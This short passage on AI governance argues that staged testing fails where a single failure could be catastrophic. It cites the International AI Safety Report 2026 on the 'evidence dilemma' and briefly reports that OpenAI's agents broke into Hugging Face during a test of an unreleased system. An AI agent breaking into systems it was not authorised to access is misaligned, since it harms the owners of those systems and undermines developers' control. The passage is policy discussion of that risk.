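This argument depends on the hospital being able to count the errors and stop. It doesn't apply where one failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, because the first stage might cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting on weak evidence may lead to ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased system, so developers need some of the proof before they even test models that can act on other people's computers, as well as before they release them.
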